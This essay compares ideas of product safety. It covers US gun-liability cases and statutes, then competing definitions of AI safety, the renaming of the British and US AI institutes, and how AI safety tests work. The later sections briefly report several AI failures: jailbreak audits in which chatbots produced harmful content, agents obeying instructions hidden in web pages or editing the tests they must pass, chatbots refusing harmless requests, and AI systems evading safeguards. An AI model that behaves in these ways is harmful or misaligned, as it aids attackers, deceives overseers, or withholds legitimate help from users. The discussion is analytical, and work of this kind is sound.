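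Eldridge also refused to weigh the revolver's risks against its benefits, because he thought that test applied only when something had gone wrong with a product. His examples were a machine that tipped over, a motor home that exploded and a power press that caught a worker's hands. The press is an awkward example because it may have come down on the hands exactly as it would on a sheet of metal, with no part failing. It differs from the revolver mainly in its purpose, since people buy revolvers to be able to wound someone but nobody buys a press to crush hands. The rule therefore seems to be that a hazard is not a defect when it is the purpose of the product. The US military's safety standard excludes intended harm in a similar way.

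Eldridge then made an exception for "Saturday Night Specials", cheap, short-barrelled handguns that are easy to hide. He reasoned that they were too inaccurate and unreliable for police work, sport or protection, so their makers knew or should have known that buyers would use them mainly for crime. He cited a magazine report in which a salesman for Rohm's American subsidiary recommended one model to shops near a "ghetto area" and said he would be afraid to fire another. Anyone who made or sold such a gun would be strictly liable to innocent people shot with it during a crime. Apart from Kelley's own case, the ruling covered only guns that shops sold after 3 October 1985, according to *The Implications of Kelley from the Plaintiff's Perspective*.

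Under category liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a product that should not have been sold at all, even if no one could have designed it better. Courts rarely accept this idea. New Jersey's highest court allowed a similar argument about an above-ground swimming pool in 1983, and Louisiana's allowed one about asbestos in 1986, but legislators in both states soon restricted it.

Oddly, the *Kelley* ruling spared makers of well-made small revolvers from liability, although those guns would work better for a robber too. Quality mattered because a homeowner can't rely on a badly made gun, so it has few benefits to weigh against its risks. But a cheap gun may be the only one a poor household can afford, and some buyers will want it for protection. Eldridge also admitted that the term "Saturday Night Special" had no clear definition. Juries would have to decide after each shooting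 whether the gun was one, using factors such as price, barrel length and workmanship.

In 1988 Maryland's legislature responded by ending strict liability for criminals' use of guns and creating a board to list the handguns that dealers could sell. The board had to consider much the same factors as Eldridge's juries, including concealability, accuracy, quality and usefulness for lawful purposes. Opponents forced a referendum, and voters kept the law. Maryland had accepted that some handguns were too dangerous for their limited usefulness, but a board rather than a jury would decide which ones, before they were sold. This was more predictable for manufacturers than a jury's verdict, though it could keep a model out of the state.

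### Black Talon bullets

In December 1993 Colin Ferguson opened fire on a Long Island commuter train, killing six people and wounding nineteen. His pistol was loaded with Black Talons, hollow-point bullets made by the Olin Corporation. On impact each bullet opened into six sharp petals that tore tissue. Olin had developed the bullet for police but also sold it to the public. Olin stopped public sales after an outcry in November 1993, but Ferguson had allegedly bought his ammunition earlier that year.

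Two survivors of a shooting and the family of a man killed in it sued Olin, which made the bullets, and lost. In *McCarthy v. Olin Corporation* (1997), Judge Thomas Meskill wrote for a federal appeals court that the bullets were not defective, because Olin had designed them to expand and wound. He also refused to weigh their risk against their utility. He reasoned that courts use that test to see whether a different design would have avoided an unwanted risk, and that there was no point in looking for a safer version of a product whose purpose was to kill or maim.

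Judge Guido Calabresi dissented. He wanted New York's highest court to decide whether Olin had a duty to the victims, and he thought a jury could find that selling the bullets to the public did more harm than good. He also pointed out that bullets without the talons were a safer alternative.

The judges' disagreement about alternatives depends on how broadly one defines the product. Olin could have sold less destructive bullets if its product was simply bullets, but no harmless version was possible if its product was bullets that tear tissue. Calabresi cited a draft of the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, which discussed a toy gun that fires hard pellets. A soft ball would be a reasonable alternative if the product is a toy gun, but not if it is a toy gun that hurts. The same draft rejected category liability for common products such as alcohol, tobacco and firearms.

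Even a jury that accepted Calabresi's approach might have sided with Olin. Expanding bullets are less likely to pass through an attacker and hit someone behind, which is one reason police use them. Under Meskill's rule, no jury would compare that benefit with the extra injuries the bullets cause.

### Why the product-safety agency can't regulate guns

In June 1999 Jordan Garris, aged three, fatally shot himself while playing with his father's pistol. His mother sued the manufacturer, Sturm, Ruger & Co., and lost. In *Halliday v. Sturm, Ruger & Co., Inc.* (2002), Maryland's highest court declined to weigh the pistol's risks against its benefits because the pistol had not malfunctioned. When Jordan died, federal rules already required disposable lighters to be child-resistant.

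The agency behind those rules, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, has no power over guns. Congress created it in 1972 to protect the public from unreasonable risks. But the law's definition of a consumer product, in the U.S. Code's *§ 2052. Definitions*, excludes anything subject to a federal tax that covers guns and ammunition. It also excludes cars, aircraft and pesticides, but other federal agencies regulate the safety of those. In 1974 campaigners tried a different approach and petitioned the Commission to ban handgun bullets as a hazardous substance. Congress ruled out such a ban in 1976.

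The Commission can therefore order a recall of a toy gun, a holster or a gun safe, but not of a pistol. *Regulating Guns as Products* (Cavataro 2024) describes the consequences for owners of the Remington 700, a popular rifle. The minutes of a 1979 company safety meeting include an estimate that at least 1% of the two million rifles made before 1975, or 20,000, could fire when someone merely released the safety. According to Cavataro, Remington did nothing about the problem until it settled a class action in 2013.

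Gun owners who opposed Commission oversight feared that officials would ban guns in the name of safety. That fear is reasonable if "safe" means minimal hazard. Cavataro proposes that Congress let the Commission set standards and order recalls, but forbid it from acting to reduce gun violence, suicide, or the number of guns. A pistol would count as defective if it fired without a trigger pull or failed to fire when its owner needed it.

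This would write the controlled-use account into the agency's mandate, and it would address only a small part of the harm, since few gun deaths are accidents. It would also leave some cases unclear, because Cavataro would stop the Commission from regulating to prevent harm from "intentional or culpable" use. A lock that a toddler can't open looks like an ordinary safety feature, but a manufacturer could argue that the parent was culpable for leaving a pistol within reach. Bills in both houses of Congress in 2026, listed in the Congressional Record's index under *Consumer Product Safety Act*, would remove the exclusion of firearms.

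### The 2005 Act

In the 1990s, cities began to sue gun companies over crime. Chicago's 1998 suit accused manufacturers, distributors and shops of creating a public nuisance. New Orleans challenged the design of the guns, arguing that companies should have used technology that let only a gun's owner fire it. *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the law that Congress passed in 2005 to stop such suits.

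The Act bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over criminal or unlawful misuse of their products. Its findings, in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, state that companies should not be liable for crimes committed with guns that "function as designed and intended". This is Eldridge's main rule in *Kelley*, without the exception for cheap handguns.

The Act has several exceptions. For example, a victim can still sue a dealer who handed a gun to someone likely to misuse it, or a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation led to the harm. Victims can also sue over defects in design or manufacture, which is why people injured by a holstered SIG Sauer P320 can take the company to court. But if the gun went off because of a "volitional act that constituted a criminal offense", then under the U.S. Code, that act is the only legal cause of the injury, even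 if the gun was defective.

This limit reaches some shootings that most people would call accidents. In 2001 a 13-year-old boy in Illinois found his father's Beretta, removed the magazine and, thinking the pistol was empty, pulled the trigger and killed his friend Josh Adames. Adames's family argued that Beretta should have fitted a magazine disconnect, which would have prevented the shot. Although the boy hadn't meant to hurt anyone, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2009 because he had pulled the trigger deliberately and a juvenile court had found that he committed an offence. The family would have had a much better chance of suing over the pistol's design if it had gone off when he dropped it.

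Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on the exception for companies that break the law when they sued Remington, arguing that its advertising of the rifle used in the shooting violated Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. The state's highest court let the claim proceed in 2019, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. New York and other states have since passed laws about how gun companies do business, partly to give victims a statute to rely on when they sue. *Cynical Strategies To Subvert The Protection Of Lawful Commerce In Arms Act* (John Commerford, 2026) calls these laws an explicit attempt to get around Congress. Supporters of the laws can answer that Congress itself chose to let states regulate gun sales and marketing.

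### Mexico's lawsuit

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor in 2021. It argued that the 2005 Act did not protect the companies because they had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers supplying the drug cartels. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit in June 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion.

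Kagan accepted that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it, but she reasoned that to aid a crime, a company has to do something to help it succeed. She contrasted two earlier cases. In the first, a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed no more than 400 weaker ones a year. It gave him discounts and kept selling after officials warned that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Court held that the pharmacy had joined in his crime. In the second, the terrorist group ISIS used Twitter and other platforms as anyone else could, and the Court held that the companies were not liable for merely failing to stop it.

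Kagan found the gun makers' position closer to Twitter's. The gun makers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not identified the dealers who broke the law. She also found that the gun makers were not liable merely because they could have done more to find those dealers and cut off their supply.

Mexico also objected to how the companies designed their guns, citing military-style rifles, pistols with Spanish names that appealed to cartel members, and serial numbers that criminals could remove. Kagan replied that many law-abiding people buy the same guns, and that federal law doesn't require serial numbers that nobody can deface. A harder-to-remove number would have made the guns easier to trace without making them less useful to their owners, so it would have been an improvement on almost any view of safety. But Kagan was deciding whether the companies had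 taken part in a crime, and leaving out a feature that the law doesn't require is weak evidence of that.

The ruling for the manufacturers is narrow. The justices did not decide how closely a company's violation must be linked to a shooting. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that some suits remain possible. A company could still be liable if it sold to a known trafficker on special terms, as the pharmacy did with its doctor.

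### California's list of permitted handguns

California has gone further than Congress by regulating handgun design directly. Since 2001, its dealers have generally been able to sell only models on a state list, although police officers can buy others. The law behind the list, the Unsafe Handgun Act, contains requirements that are based on different ideas of safety.

| Requirement | What it does | Harm it addresses |
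|---|---|---|
| Firing test | Each test gun must fire 600 rounds with no more than six malfunctions | A gun that fails its owner |
| Drop test | The gun must not fire when dropped | Accidents |
| Loaded-chamber indicator and magazine disconnect | Show that a round is in the chamber; stop the gun from firing without its magazine | Accidents when someone thinks the gun is empty |
| Microstamping | Prints a tiny code on each cartridge case as the gun fires | Crimes, by helping police trace the gun |

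The first two requirements closely match the controlled-use account, which demands that a gun always fire on command and never otherwise. The third would probably have saved Josh Adames, though the disconnect makes the gun slightly less ready for its owner. The law requires microstamping because the person holding the pistol may be a criminal, a problem the controlled-use account leaves to other laws. Microstamping doesn't help that person or make the pistol less hazardous, but it could reduce deliberate shootings if it helped police catch or deter the people responsible.

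It is unclear how often microstamping would help. A shooter can pick up the cartridge cases, file down the part that stamps the code or use a revolver, which doesn't eject its cases. The code also identifies only the gun, and many criminals get their guns on the street or the underground market, so it would often lead police to an earlier owner instead of the shooter. That could still help police find people who buy guns on behalf of criminals.

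Legislators approved microstamping in 2007, and the requirement took effect in 2013. No manufacturer made a pistol that met it at the time, so the state stopped adding new semiautomatic designs to the list. Older models could stay, including some with neither a chamber indicator nor a magazine disconnect. For a decade, a rule aimed at crime kept newer pistols out of California's shops even when they had better protection against accidents. Gun-rights groups saw this as a gradual ban, while supporters of the rule blamed manufacturers for refusing to try the technology. In 2023 a federal judge blocked the requirement after finding that no pistol on sale anywhere had all three of the newer features. Legislators passed another law that year to bring microstamping back from 2028 if it proved workable.

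### Should makers pay for buyers' crimes?

Calabresi's main argument for liability was economic. If a company had to pay for the harm its product causes, the price would rise to cover the harm, but people who still wanted the product could buy it, which a ban would prevent. Suppose criminals with a certain model of pistol cause $50 million of harm a year, and a million are in use. Each pistol then accounts for an average of $50 a year, or $1,000 over twenty years. If the maker had to pay, it would have a strong reason to keep its pistols away from criminals.

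Critics can object that a careful owner would pay the same $1,000 as a robber, and that the maker would pay for the injuries its pistols caused but receive nothing for those they prevented. Supporters can answer that buyers already pay the maker for their own protection when they buy the pistol. The maker would go unpaid only for benefits to other people, such as a burglar staying away from a neighbour's house, and nobody has a reliable figure for those.

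Opponents also argue that the criminal is the one responsible. Commerford's claim that American law has long held nobody liable for a third party's crimes is too sweeping. Calabresi cited New York cases in which landlords and tavern owners had a duty to protect people from crimes they could foresee. Senator Dianne Feinstein similarly objected in 2005 that companies are generally liable for their own negligence even if someone else is liable too. But a tavern owner deals directly with customers and can throw out a violent one, while a gun maker may never have heard of the dealer or the buyer. A duty to stop supplying dealers whom police have repeatedly linked to crime would be easier to defend than a duty to prevent every shooting.

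Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreeing with the result in Mexico's case, wrote that the suit asked courts to restrict practices that legislatures and voters had declined to prohibit. This objection is a good reason not to let one jury effectively ban a product nationwide, but it is less convincing when the complaint is about a hidden fault. Sharkey argues that lawsuits reveal information about a product's risks that regulators can then use. No federal regulator oversees gun design, so lawsuits are one of the few ways to discover a problem like Remington's.

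Finally, liability might drive lawful products off the market, as Meskill warned. During the debate on the 2005 Act, opponents pointed out that only 57 of the 10 million injury and similar civil suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the gun industry. Supporters replied that a single loss could ruin a company. This happened to Bryco Arms, a Californian manufacturer that went bankrupt after a jury found against it in 2003. A babysitter was trying to unload one of its pistols, which required switching off the safety, when it fired and paralysed a seven-year-old boy, Brandon Maxfield. The claim was about the pistol's design rather than a buyer's crime, so the 2005 Act would probably still allow it.

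## What researchers and governments mean by AI safety

AI safety is both a field of research and a quality people want in an AI system. Researchers in the field try to make AI models follow instructions reliably, test them for dangerous abilities and propose rules for the companies that build them. They have never agreed on what unites this work. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in 2023, but by mid-2025 both governments had removed "safety" from the institutes' names.

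Many definitions of AI safety differ on whether a model is safe if it writes password-stealing software for a paying customer who asks for it. The model has worked properly on the controlled-use account, and the police are responsible for dealing with the thief. The minimal-hazard account classes the model as unsafe because people lose their passwords whether or not it followed its user's instructions.

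The table sorts five definitions by how they would apply to the thief. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini quote three of them in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025): one from an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, and one from the US institute. The other two come from *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), by Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, and from the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by 96 experts.

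| Source | What safety involves | Does it cover the thief? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Reducing "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from poor design | No | Controlled use |
| CSET | Finding the causes of unintended behaviour and making systems work reliably | No | Controlled use |
| Habli | Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI | No, he treats malicious harm as a security event | Some of each |
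| US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Understanding and reducing the risks of advanced AI | Probably | Minimal hazard |
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | Avoiding harmful outputs, including use for "nefarious purposes" | Yes | Minimal hazard |

### A field defined by harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose the broadest of these definitions, under which research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI. This covers work on biased hiring software and invasions of privacy as well as terrorism and machines that escape human control. It excludes work with other aims, such as asking whether a company has any right to the power its AI gives it, or seeking justice for people an algorithm has already wronged.

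Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this definition against two narrower ones. Many researchers reserve "AI safety" for catastrophes that future systems might cause. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering and include only projects that use methods such as hazard identification and risk analysis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition would be best to have. They say a good one should explain why the field's central projects belong together, and using it should help to reduce harm.

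On the first test, they point out that most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and that the methods are much the same whether the harm is small or catastrophic. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. The engineering definition would exclude proposals to license the largest models and theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, although both are well-established parts of the field.

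For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first supports whatever work is likely to reduce harm the most. The other two do the same, but one considers only future catastrophes and the other only engineering. These restricted communities will miss some good projects and ignore some useful experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a focus on catastrophe could let companies talk about safety while resisting rules about present harms. They deny that their own definition would neglect catastrophes, because research on them could still win support on its merits, though they suspect other work would rank higher.

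The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the unrestricted community does best mainly when it is assumed to know which projects will reduce harm the most. Real funders know far more about biased hiring software than about disasters that have never happened, and they may favour results they can measure. Setting money aside for catastrophes could be a sensible precaution, like the lifeboats on Hansson's ship. The first argument is stronger. If hate speech and bomb instructions have a common cause, the people who study them should at least read each other's work.

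### How the term widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the meaning of "safety" has grown. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the way words about harm gradually take on broader meanings. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. People later extended it to milder acts, such as single or unintended ones (vertical creep), and to new settings, such as offices and the internet (horizontal creep).

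Fearnley and Habli start from engineers' usual definition of safety, which covers only harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that in discussions of AI the word has crept horizontally to cover social injustice and threats to humanity's survival. The British institute's early list of "safety-relevant properties", for instance, included biased outputs and influence on democracy. The word has also crept vertically, from severe psychological injury to ordinary emotional wellbeing, as researchers began to worry about people becoming dependent on chatbots.

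Those who favor a wider concept of AI safety think people who consider many harms together can notice how one leads to another. They also think it puts pressure on developers to state which harms they have dealt with. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

One drawback is that "safety" comes to cover too much. After Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine a workplace safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination and look after laid-off workers. The field has also split into factions, and some researchers avoid the label because they don't want to be associated with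 predictions of human extinction. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

Extinction is a recent addition to safety when compared with engineering standards. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that people have used "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe for as long as the phrase has existed, so bias and loneliness are later additions to its meaning.

### Dividing the field by intent

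Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), three computer scientists at Ohio State University, propose an even narrower meaning of the term in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They would use "safety" to mean avoiding unintended harm, and "security" to mean withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation and checks that the numbers match. This catches accidental errors, but an enemy who intercepts the message can change it and calculate a new checksum. To prevent that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The best reason to treat accidents and attacks as separate problems is that a method that works well against one can be useless against the other. Nuclear weapons have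 coded locks as well as protection against lightning for the same reason.

The password thief is harder to classify. He intends the harm, so it isn't a safety failure, but he only uses the model rather than attacking it. Lin and colleagues discuss attackers who trick a chatbot into ignoring its filters, but no one needs to trick a model without filters. Elsewhere they count the deliberate use of chatbots to write malicious code as a security problem, so they evidently mean to include him. "Security" then has to cover protecting people from a model's users as well as protecting the model itself. A company that guards its model well against theft may do nothing for the people whose passwords are stolen.

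The division is also hard to apply to an AI system that works against its own operators. Lin and colleagues class misaligned goals as a safety problem. But a system trying to get around its safeguards could adapt to them, as Alice's enemy does, and researchers would need security methods to stop it. The choice of method may depend less on whether a person intended the harm than on whether anything is actively working around the safeguard.

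### Can a model be safe at all?

A model is the trained program. A system also includes the software around it and, on a broad definition, the people who use it and the rules they follow. Leveson argues that safety is a property of whole systems, and several writers have applied her argument to AI and concluded that it is a mistake to call a model "safe".

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology objects that the *International AI Safety Report* defines a system as models plus components such as filters and interfaces, which leaves out the users. He also thinks the report confuses safety with reliability. A highly accurate facial recognition system can help a malicious government persecute a minority, but an AI weather forecast for pilots can be wrong without endangering anyone, because pilots also get live measurements and train for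 sudden changes.

Dobbe also criticises the report for describing malfunctions as "unintended harm". Users may not foresee malfunctions, but developers can once they know how a model tends to fail. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can establish that a product is safe without specifying what it is for. For safety-critical work, he would often prefer simpler models with a narrower purpose. This is good advice for a hospital choosing software, but it does little to stop the password thief, who will pick whichever model helps him most.

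In *AI safety is not a model property* (Normal Tech, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures people to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline with a link in it. The harmful part is the page, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary biology. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for a few outputs, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

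The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared AI to a laptop in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (Ng, 2025). People can use a laptop well or badly, but nobody campaigns for "laptop safety", and he prefers to talk about using AI responsibly. He makes an exception for products such as aeroplanes. An aeroplane is unsafe if it is likely to have a mishap even with a skilled and attentive pilot, because the fault is then in how it was built. This sense of "unsafe" is close to the controlled-use account, and it applies to some AI. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, is unsafe in the same sense if it deletes files that its careful user wanted to keep.

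Jeffrey Snover, a software engineer, went further after attending a workshop on Leveson's methods. "Systems can be safe or unsafe. Components cannot," he wrote in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (Snover, 2026). He argues that a hospital's system is unsafe if it keeps the only copy of its patient records on one hard disk, but that the same disk can be part of a safe system that copies everything to three distant data centres. An app that can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog" is safe, he says, however clever the model inside it is, but the same model could be dangerous if it made diagnoses in an emergency room with no doctor. Snover admits that engineers lack the figures they would need to do this kind of analysis well, because models, unlike disks, don't come with measured failure rates.

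### What the surroundings cannot change

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some protections belong in the model and others in its surroundings, and that deciding which goes where takes skill. His point can be put more strongly, because a model's abilities and how easily people can copy it limit what protections in its surroundings can achieve.

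If the model inside Snover's app can only classify pictures of food, nobody can use it to design a virus, whatever system they build around it. If the model is a very capable general-purpose one, the app is safe only while the restriction on its answers stays in place. Snover is right that the app makes the difference, but an app built on the general-purpose model has to block many more dangerous uses.

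The distinction between hazard and risk settles part of this dispute. The risk from a model depends on who uses it and how, but the model itself can still be more or less hazardous. Storing less of one chemical would have made the Bhopal plant safer. AI developers can similarly reduce a model's hazard by removing dangerous technical information from its training data, a method Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention.

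Building safety into the model itself matters more when people can copy the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close accounts, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept is a possible safety advantage. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy without those controls. If 1,000 organisations run copies and each independently has a 99% chance of adding adequate safeguards, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000. A change made to the model before publication reaches every copy, although a determined user may be able to undo it. Snover's hard disk doesn't raise this problem because a disk can't be duplicated the way a model can.

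Narayanan and Kapoor would judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of other tools people already have. With colleagues, they found that openly released models added little risk when used to automate searches for software flaws, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent. These findings are from early 2024, and such findings go out of date as models improve.

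The phishing argument should last longer, because even a very capable model can't judge a web page it isn't shown. But this argument also weakens as people hand over more of the work. A criminal who has one AI agent run the whole fraud, including the fake page, gives it the context it was missing. He could still split the job between several agents, though that would take more time and effort.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a method that considers both a model's abilities and the circumstances in which someone might misuse them. Evaluators ask who might do harm, what that person can already do, which bottleneck the model removes, and which human and physical obstacles remain. An expert programmer who wants to steal passwords may save only a few hours by using a model, while a beginner may gain a new ability. Evaluators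 need to test the model to know what it can do, but they can't work out the added risk from that test alone.

### A "safe" AGI

Some researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI) "safe" at a level of risk that most engineers would reject. AGI is AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022) calls an AGI safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. So8res is the username of Nate Soares, who then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and took the idea from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AGI that only just met this standard would kill more than 500 million people on average. American nuclear weapons, by comparison, must have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident.

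Soares doesn't think a 50% chance of catastrophe is good enough. He expects an AGI built with current methods to kill everyone, so he thinks most of the difficulty is in getting the risk well below certainty. He also thinks that anyone who got it down to 50% could probably go much lower. He compares this to improving a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which an engineer can do by running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer. That method works only if the errors are independent, and it can't be used on an AGI if a single failure could kill a billion people.

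David Johnston, a commenter, asked whether two such AGIs in parallel universes would have only a 25% chance of both causing the disaster. They would if the 50% risk for each came from chance events. If it came from doubt about whether the training method works at all, the two would probably succeed or fail together, and an engineer would learn very little from repetition.

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares, explained in the comments why harmlessness isn't enough for them. He wrote that people already know how to build AI that doesn't destroy the world. But AGI is "easily-copied software", so one harmless AGI doesn't stop somebody else from running a lethal one. He wants an AGI that can prevent this, which requires choosing the right task, making the AGI capable enough and directing it reliably at that task without catastrophic side effects.

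Soares's standard fits the minimal-hazard account because it counts deaths regardless of who gave the orders. Reliably directing an AGI, as Bensinger describes it, is controlled use on an enormous scale. Another commenter objected to letting a single project take drastic action on everyone's behalf and preferred several layers of protection, including monitoring. Bensinger replied that a fire brigade doesn't hold a vote while the building burns. The objection still has force, because everyone else's safety would depend on the judgement of whoever controlled the AGI.

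### The renamed institutes

Official language changed quickly in 2025. At an international summit in Paris that February, US Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which Ng welcomed. Days later, on 14 February, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government also gave it a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

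In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted it had concentrated on security from the start. Kyle said its work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. His statement is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier list, which included bias and discrimination, unless it had done little work on them.

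The British remit still went beyond misuse. Later that month, the government warned Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people (statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025). "Security" here is broader than in Lin and colleagues' proposal, because the government wants to protect the public from AI and its users as well as protect AI systems from attack. The institute's remit now covers the password thief but not a biased hiring program.

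The American change came on 3 June 2025, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had gone on too long under the guise of national security, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and look for malign foreign influence through rival countries' AI.

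The word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks. Evaluators can demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software, but demonstrating in advance that a future model would escape control is much harder. If safety includes allowing for what nobody yet knows, as Möller, Hansson and Peterson argued, an agency that waits for a demonstration will sometimes act too late. The restriction does help a small agency by keeping it from spending time on risks it cannot measure.

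Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. The official description of CAISI partly supports both views. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, called it industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems and for research on "harnessing and securing" their potential. A company could still ask CAISI to test whether a model helps with chemical weapons, but nothing in that description requires the company to do so.

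## What tests of AI models measure

The same model may score well or badly on a safety test, whether CAISI or someone else runs it, depending on what the testers count. A model that refuses every request will never help a password thief, but nobody would pay to use it. One that obeys every request works as well for the thief as for honest users.

| What testers count | Example of a bad result | Account it serves |
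|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | A chatbot advises a would-be attacker on rifles | Minimal hazard |
| Refusals of legitimate requests | A chatbot won't tell a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous | Controlled use (always work on command) |
| Cheating and broken instructions | An agent edits the test it was told to pass | Controlled use (never act otherwise) |
| Obedience to strangers | An agent follows orders hidden in a web page | Controlled use (only for authorised users) |

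Refusals are the hardest results to classify. A refusal looks like a jammed pistol to the person typing, but the developer trained the model to refuse, so it may be working as intended. Whether it has failed depends on who the authorised user is: the developer, the business paying for access or the person at the keyboard. The Pentagon's objection to restricted models in 2026 was partly about this question.

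### Help for attackers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with questions from users who seemed to be planning violence. According to ASIS International, Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. ChatGPT gave maps of a high school to a user interested in school violence. Microsoft's Copilot wrote that it needed to be careful, then gave detailed advice about rifles.

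This is a fairly crude measure of minimal hazard. It counts how often a chatbot helped but not how much the help added to what an attacker could already find. A school map, for example, may be on the school's own website. The result is still troubling, because these users had shown an interest in violence, and a shop assistant who heard the same conversation would probably have stopped helping.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) at McGill University tried harder to break the safeguards, running 420 attacks, each a conversation of several turns, against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. In 145 of them, or 35%, the product generated the harmful content in full. The researchers were attacking on purpose, so the 35% doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

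The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* also found a fortyfold gap between products, which the average doesn't show. Under the same attack, one product refused almost every time, while another complied about two times in three. Claude's protection was mostly in the model, while Meta's was in a classifier, a separate program that screens the product's output. The versions sold to software developers had weaker protection than the consumer apps. One update to Gemini left its overall failure rate roughly unchanged but made some harms more likely and others less likely. A score for "Gemini" therefore describes one product on one date. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety isn't a property of models, though Claude's result supports O'Keefe's reply that it sometimes is.

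### Refusing the wrong people

*XSTest* (Paul Röttger and colleagues, 2023) uses 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones to find models that react to alarming words. One prompt, "How do I kill a Python process?", asks how to stop a computer program. *OR-Bench* (Justin Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested models from eight families on a much larger set of such prompts. Models that refused harmful prompts more often generally refused harmless ones more often too.

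The trade-off can be small on plain requests. In an August 2025 addendum to its system card, or safety report, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's rules, up from 97.27% for its predecessor. The model refused 0.08% of harmless requests, up from 0.05%. These results don't conflict with the McGill researchers' findings, because Anthropic's tests mostly used plain requests rather than persistent attacks.

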